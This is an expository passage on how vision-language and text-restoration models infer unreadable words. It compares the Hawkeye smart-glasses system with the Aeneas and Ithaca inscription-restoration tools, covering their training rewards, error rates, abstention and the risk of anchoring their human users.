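A second model is the easiest of these checks to add. In *Consensus Entropy*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) compare the readings of several VLMs, accept them when they are close and send the rest to a stronger model. On 1,000 PDF pages that people had scored for accuracy, measuring agreement with one other model identified quality better (F1 of 48 to 51) than asking that model to judge the text (36 to 40). As with the Berrutti transcriptions, though, the models might agree because they share a language prior.

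### Withholding a passage or marking a word

LRP and GRC both accept or reject a whole output. That is reasonable for a speed limit or one word on a sign, but it becomes wasteful as the text gets longer. If each word has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, an eight-word line is entirely right 85% of the time, a 50-word passage 36% of the time, and a 300-word page about once in 430 pages. Perfect pages would be more common if errors clustered, but a system that returned only perfect pages would still return very few. A probe that gives one score to a whole page has the same problem, because almost every page contains an error.

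Withholding the account book's line about washing because the first name is uncertain would also hide "Holm", "two days'" and the reason for the payment. An uncertainty tag, as in *Teaching LLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR*, keeps all of these, along with the guess at the first name.

How much good text a system loses by withholding lines depends on how the errors are spread across them. If a page has ten words per line and 20 doubtful words, each on a different line, withholding those lines hides 180 good words. Withholding hides no good words if the 20 doubtful words are instead two whole lines ruined by water, and a gap is easier to read than 20 tagged guesses in a row. In the Berrutti region that the researchers judged to have no recoverable text, withholding the whole passage would have been right.

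Jin and colleagues approve or reject each field on a form separately, so a doubtful total goes to a person while the date and the supplier's name go through. An archive could do the same by cutting its pages into words or table cells and running GRC on each, at 4.5 times the cost. But the model would then lose the surrounding sentence, which helps it read faded words and also leads it to guess.

One advantage of withholding a guess instead of tagging it is that search software can't strip the warning and keep the guess, so "Maria" never enters the index. The system still has to mark the gap, or readers won't know that text is missing.

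## Hawkeye and Aeneas: systems built to infer missing text

Withholding doubtful readings keeps a false "Maria" out of the index, but it also keeps out every correct guess. For some users, a probable reading is more useful than a gap, and researchers have built systems that supply such readings. Hawkeye, which Tang and Shin presented in 2026, is a VLM for smart glasses that reads text too small or blurred to make out easily. Aeneas, which Google DeepMind and university historians described in *Nature* in July 2025, proposes text for the gaps in damaged Latin inscriptions.

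Hawkeye and Aeneas are both designed to infer words from context. A historian using Aeneas knows which letters it inferred, but someone wearing the Hawkeye glasses doesn't.

### Filming while walking backwards

To train a model on unreadable text, developers first have to know what the text says. KIE-HVQA and Blur-OCR solved this by damaging clean images with software. Tang and Shin used real footage. They recruited 244 people online to capture everyday objects with writing on them, mostly on video. Those filming started close enough to read the text, then took five to ten steps back.

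Software took up to six frames from each video and cut out the object. The median height of the text was 28 pixels in the first frame and 10.9 in the last. GPT-5 transcribed the sharp opening of each video, and its transcription served as the correct text for all of that video's frames. The benchmark has 6,734 video frames for training and 1,331 for testing. People checked the labels of the videos set aside for validation and testing, and changed 20% of those labels.

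An archive rarely has anything like that first frame. It would need a photograph of the account book from before the stain.

The method's weakness is that all the frames share one label. Tang and Shin warn that a label may include words that a distant frame no longer shows, and that training on it would reward guessing. They don't say how often this happens, but in 8.6% of frames the median text height was below 7 pixels, and the fine print would be smaller.

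Another of their experiments suggests that the risk is real. They added ordinary photos to the training data with automatic labels that averaged 43 words, compared with 93 in the labels people had checked, and the model learned to stop early. If a model can learn to leave words out from labels that omit visible text, it could well learn to make words up from labels that include text that isn't visible.

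### A reward for matching words

Hawkeye comes in two sizes, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Each first learned to reproduce the labels and then went through GRPO, with eight outputs per frame. The reward is a word-overlap score that ignores word order:

F = 2 × matching words / (words written + words in the correct text)

For the stained line in the account book, which has eight words, it works out like this:

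| What the model writes for the first name | Matching words | Words written | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marta | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| nothing | 7 | 7 | 0.93 |
| Maria | 7 | 8 | 0.88 |
| [illegible] | 7 | 8 | 0.88 |

The software counts "illegible" as a word that isn't on the page, so marking a name as illegible gets the same score as writing the wrong name. A model can therefore never raise its reward by using the marker, and it scores better than in either case if it leaves the name out without marking the gap.

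Under this reward, unlike CER, a wrong guess scores lower than a blank, so a model should sometimes leave a blank. Adding a word raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above F/2, where F is the score without that word. With the other seven words right, the threshold is 0.47, so the model should include "Maria", which has a 0.7 chance of being right. If the stain had left only two of the eight words readable, F would be 0.4 and the threshold 0.2. If the model could read nothing, the threshold would be zero.

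So the reward encourages guessing most where the image shows least, even at the numbers on a label.

### More correct words, but no fewer invented ones

The table compares Hawkeye with the models it started from. The misread shares are what remains after subtracting the correct and missed words. Small text is text of 20 pixels or less.

| | Qwen3-VL-4B | Hawkeye 4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Hawkeye 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
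| Correct words | 57% | 70% | 61% | 70% |
| Misread words | 19% | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Missed words | 24% | 15% | 24% | 18% |
| Inserted words per true word | 1.83 | 0.80 | 1.26 | 0.60 |
| Small text: outputs stuck in a loop | 14.3% | 7.2% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Small text, without loops: output words not in the correct text | 26.5% | 26.6% | 21.4% | 24.7% |

Inserted words fell by more than half, mainly because training made it rarer for outputs to repeat a phrase until they hit the length limit. A few such outputs account for most of the inserted words. The last two rows show that training the models to infer text did not also teach them to invent less. In outputs without these loops, the share of words with no match in the correct text stayed about the same for the small model and rose by 3.3 points for the larger one, though that rise is within the margin of error.

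On small text, then, about one in four words that reach the wearer is wrong. Some of these errors are misspellings or other misreadings, so the share of invented words is lower, but the output does not distinguish any of the errors from correct words.

Part of the gain in correct words comes from better reading. The untrained models tended to focus on the largest print, while Hawkeye gave more attention to the fine print and transcribed it. Tang and Shin also tested the models on generated eye charts, where context is little help because the rows of letters don't normally spell anything. Both sizes of Hawkeye gained over 7 percentage points on letters of 7 pixels or less.

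Context probably helps a good deal in reading the objects. Across all the frames, Hawkeye 4B had a word-overlap score of 0.728, compared with 0.296 for EasyOCR and 0.162 for Tesseract, which are both dedicated OCR engines. VLMs may also have better vision than these engines, so the gap doesn't measure inference alone. Nearly a third of the objects were food and drink packages, and many of the others were books or magazines. Their wording is more predictable than that of a household's accounts, and some of it may have been in a model's training data.

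The method also worked outside the benchmark. On 91 images taken with smart glasses, including screens, street signs and printed documents, Hawkeye 8B included a higher share of the true words than the untrained model did, by 13 percentage points.

One image taken through the glasses shows the nutrition panel on a food box. The untrained 4B model returned the heading and "Calories 200", then stopped. Hawkeye returned the whole panel, including the footnote, which is far more useful to someone who can't read the box. But Hawkeye's version lists 35 grams of carbohydrate in a 20-gram serving of dry food, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong. The mistake is probably in the serving size, because the listed fat, carbohydrate and protein add up to about 200 calories. A person with diabetes who used this transcription to weigh out portions could badly misjudge how much carbohydrate they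 were eating.

### Models that returned nothing

The benchmark's prompt allowed models to abstain in one way, by outputting nothing if no text was legible. Several commercial models did so. On small text, GPT-5 returned nothing for 14.5% of frames and GPT-6 Astra for 7.4%. When GPT-5 did answer, 6.3% of its words did not appear in the correct text, about a quarter of Hawkeye's rate.

An empty answer scores zero, so leaving frames empty lowers a model's average. Hawkeye 8B beat GPT-6 Astra and two large open models on small text by 3.7 to 6.0 points. If GPT-6 Astra had guessed at the frames it left empty and scored 0.3 on them, its average would have risen by about two points. Some of Hawkeye's lead may therefore come from the other models' empty answers.

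Withholding a guess can be more useful to someone wearing the glasses than it is in an archive. The wearer can often step closer and get the sharp frame that the video started with. Hearing "too small to read" would prompt them to do that, whereas a fluent guess gives them no reason to move.

### Restoring a gap that someone has marked

Aeneas starts from typed text in which a person has already marked the gaps. As Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues (2026), in *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models*, explain, a hyphen stands for each missing character, and "#" stands for a gap of unknown length. If Aeneas worked on English account books, an editor could enter:

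> Paid to M---a Holm for two days' wash#

Aeneas never has to judge whether a letter is legible. According to Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), the system uses photographs only to estimate where an inscription came from. It restores letters using the surrounding text and what it learned from over 176,000 Latin inscriptions, so it relies entirely on what VLM researchers call a language prior.

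The user gets a ranked list of restorations. For the account book, "Maria" might come first and "Marta" second. Aeneas also retrieves parallels, which are known inscriptions with similar wording, date or origin. It highlights the parts of the input that most influenced its suggestions. If one parallel were another payment to a Marta Holm, the editor would have a good reason to prefer "Marta".

The list of suggestions goes back to Ithaca, an earlier system for Greek inscriptions. Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues trained it by hiding up to half of an inscription's characters and having it predict them (*Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, 2022). A standard VLM writes from left to right, but Ithaca starts with the missing character it can predict with the most confidence and works outwards from there. It keeps up to 100 partial versions and shows the user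 the best 20. For a gap of six characters in an Athenian inscription, it ranked the word for "alliance" first, which was correct, and then the words for "assembly" and for a treaty between a state and a foreigner. All three are common in Athenian decrees, but a historian would draw very different conclusions from each.

### How often the right text is on the list

Google DeepMind reports that for gaps of known length, up to ten characters, Aeneas's first 20 suggestions included the right restoration 73% of the time. All 20 were therefore wrong for more than a quarter of these gaps. When the length was unknown, the first 20 included the right restoration 58% of the time. Ithaca's first suggestion was right 61.8% of the time, while its first 20 included the right text 78.3% of the time.

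Zhang and colleagues tested Aeneas on 1,184 legal documents that notaries in Bologna wrote between the 11th and 13th centuries. The documents had never been public, so no model could have memorised them. The researchers trained Aeneas further on most of them and cut artificial gaps into undamaged passages of the rest.

| Gap | First suggestion right, length known | First suggestion right, length unknown | Right text in first ten, length known | Right text in first ten, length unknown |
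| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 50.7% | 24.1% | 61.2% | 43.9% |
| Up to 7 characters | 72.3% | 42.0% | 87.4% | 69.2% |
| Over 7 characters | 29.1% | 6.1% | 35.0% | 18.5% |

Knowing the length of the gap doubled the accuracy of the first suggestion. The length was exact in the test because the researchers had made the gap themselves. On a real parchment, an editor estimates it from the size of the hole, and for 6.8% of the real gaps in this collection, the editors couldn't estimate it at all. Accuracy on real damage with an estimated length probably falls between the two columns.

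A list of suggestions helps much less with long gaps. Even when the length of the gap was known, the right text ranked first only 29% of the time and in the top ten only 35% of the time, so for about two thirds of these gaps all ten suggestions were wrong. A historian who mistakes the ten suggestions for the full range of possibilities may rule out nine and feel justified in printing the tenth.

A palaeographer, an expert in old handwriting, examined five documents and judged that 13.3% of Aeneas's restorations that didn't match the correct text were still plausible Latin in grammar and context when the length of the missing text was known. In one exchange of property, for instance, "brothers" fitted as well as the correct "heirs". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the automatic scores understate how useful the models are.

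That holds for a scholar looking for ideas, but less so when the missing text is a name. Where a witness's father was called Gierard, Aeneas suggested Dominic, Lambert and Rambert. The researchers praise these as potentially correct, and without the original nobody could rule them out. But a historian tracing the family would have had to choose among three plausible but wrong names.

### Historians with and without the suggestions

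Google DeepMind also tested how much Aeneas helps people. Twenty-three historians who regularly work with inscriptions restored texts from a set of 60 and estimated when and where they were written, first alone, then with Aeneas's parallels or with both its parallels and predictions. *AI for the ancient world* (Evans, 2025) adds that the historians ranged from master's students to professors and had limited time.

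For restoration and location, historians using Aeneas did better than either historians or Aeneas alone. For dating, the parallels more than halved the historians' average error, but did not make them more accurate than Aeneas alone. The Debrief's *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist* gives an average error of 31 years for historians alone, 14 for historians with the parallels and 13 for Aeneas alone.

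The historians found the parallels useful as starting points in 90% of cases, and their confidence rose by 44%. That overall figure doesn't show whether the added confidence came with right answers. An editor may also feel more confident because seeing "Maria" at the top of a list made them stop considering Marta, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. If the historians returned to the same inscriptions, some of the improvement could also come from having a second look.

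The earlier test of Ithaca offers some indirect evidence about anchoring. Two graduate students of ancient history restored 25.3% of gaps correctly on their own and 71.7% with Ithaca's 20 suggestions. Accepting the first suggestion every time would have scored about 62%, so they must have rejected it fairly often and been right to do so. They may still have been anchored to the list as a whole, and we can't tell from the figures how they behaved when the right text wasn't on it. The result is also far from precise, because it comes from only two people, who averaged 50 restorations in two hours.

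Evans, a historian at Macquarie University, thinks filling gaps is probably the least useful thing Aeneas does for research. A restoration by software is as speculative as one by a human authority, and as likely to lead "the unwary" to unsafe conclusions. Evans sees more value in the parallels, which a historian can look up and check against the original objects. The developers similarly describe the output as a starting point for research.

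### Formulas, names and earlier restorations

Most Roman inscriptions are quite formulaic, which makes them good material for a system that predicts text. It also means that Aeneas is strongest where a trained editor needs least help. Anne Rogerson, a Latin scholar at the University of Sydney, makes both points in a news report reproduced in Language Log's *AI for reconstructing degraded Latin text*, saying that Aeneas may be less helpful with a truly unique text.

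In the Bologna documents, when the length of the missing text was known, Aeneas's first suggestion was right 68% of the time in the opening formulas and 41% of the time in the notaries' summary notes, which have a much more varied vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues point out that there were also fewer notes to learn from, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

Jason Colavito, an independent researcher, described a small test of the public version of Aeneas to The Debrief. He took a complete inscription from Germany, entered about two thirds of it and asked Aeneas for the rest. It filled in common words correctly but was "not even close" on names and numbers. The palaeographer in the Bologna study was happier with the names Aeneas proposed, but the two judgements don't necessarily conflict. Colavito compared the suggestions with the actual names, while the palaeographer asked whether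 they would fit.

Rogerson defends Aeneas as making "a rational guess rather than a wild stab in the dark". Such a guess is usually right for a formulaic phrase, but for a name it will be a common name of the right length, so Marta can become Maria.

Another objection is that Ithaca's training texts included restorations by earlier editors, so the model learned from their conjectures as well as from surviving letters. This exposes Ithaca to Badian's complaint about history written from square brackets. Assael and colleagues reply that Ithaca treats no restoration as certain and only offers plausible suggestions for a scholar to consider. They add that the earlier conjectures were plausible readings that experts had accepted.

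The reply fairly describes how to use the list, but earlier conjectures still affect the ranking. An editor may take a high-ranked name as independent support for a guess that past editors often made. Ithaca's main tests avoid part of this problem because the hidden text had survived on the stone. In one demonstration, though, Assael and colleagues scored Ithaca on 378 missing characters of a damaged Athenian inscription, using a modern edition as the correct text. Its 45 "mistakes" are disagreements with the editors, who hadn't seen the lost letters either.

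### One reading or a ranked list

| | Hawkeye | Aeneas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides what is unreadable | the model, without saying so | the person who types the text |
| Evidence for an inferred word | the image and the context | the context only |
| What the user receives | one transcription | ranked restorations and parallel texts |
| Can the user see which words are inferred? | no | yes |
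| Who chooses the final reading | the model | the historian |

Hawkeye is safer in terms of the evidence behind each word, because it has at least some image to work from. But Aeneas is easier to use safely, because its users know that all the text it supplies for a gap is conjecture and can compare it with the alternatives.

The difference suits the users to some extent. A historian may spend an afternoon on one gap, while someone listening to a label through smart glasses can't compare 20 versions of it. Tang and Shin left all markup out of their transcriptions because they had a spoken or plain-text readout in mind. But the glasses could still say "unclear" before a doubtful number and read the marketing text without interruption, though the developers would need a reward that doesn't count the warning as a wrong word.

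Aeneas can also show disagreement that a single answer would hide. Historians have long argued over when the *Res Gestae Divi Augusti*, Augustus's account of his own achievements, was composed. Aeneas gave a probability distribution with two peaks, a small one around 10 to 1 BCE and a larger one around 10 to 20 CE, matching the two main theories. In Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*, project co-leader Yannis Assael calls this "a new way of modeling historical uncertainty".

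Published restorations tend to omit the alternatives. An editor who accepts the software's first suggestion prints "M[ari]a". The brackets don't show that "Marta" was the second suggestion or that software proposed both, though a TEI edition can record this.

Aeneas also depends on a transcription that marks illegible text as gaps. Suppose an archive first has a VLM transcribe the account book, and the VLM writes "Maria" without marking it as a guess. The archive then has no gap to enter into Aeneas, so Aeneas never lists "Marta" as a possibility. If the archive later restores other damaged lines, the false name becomes part of the context for those restorations.
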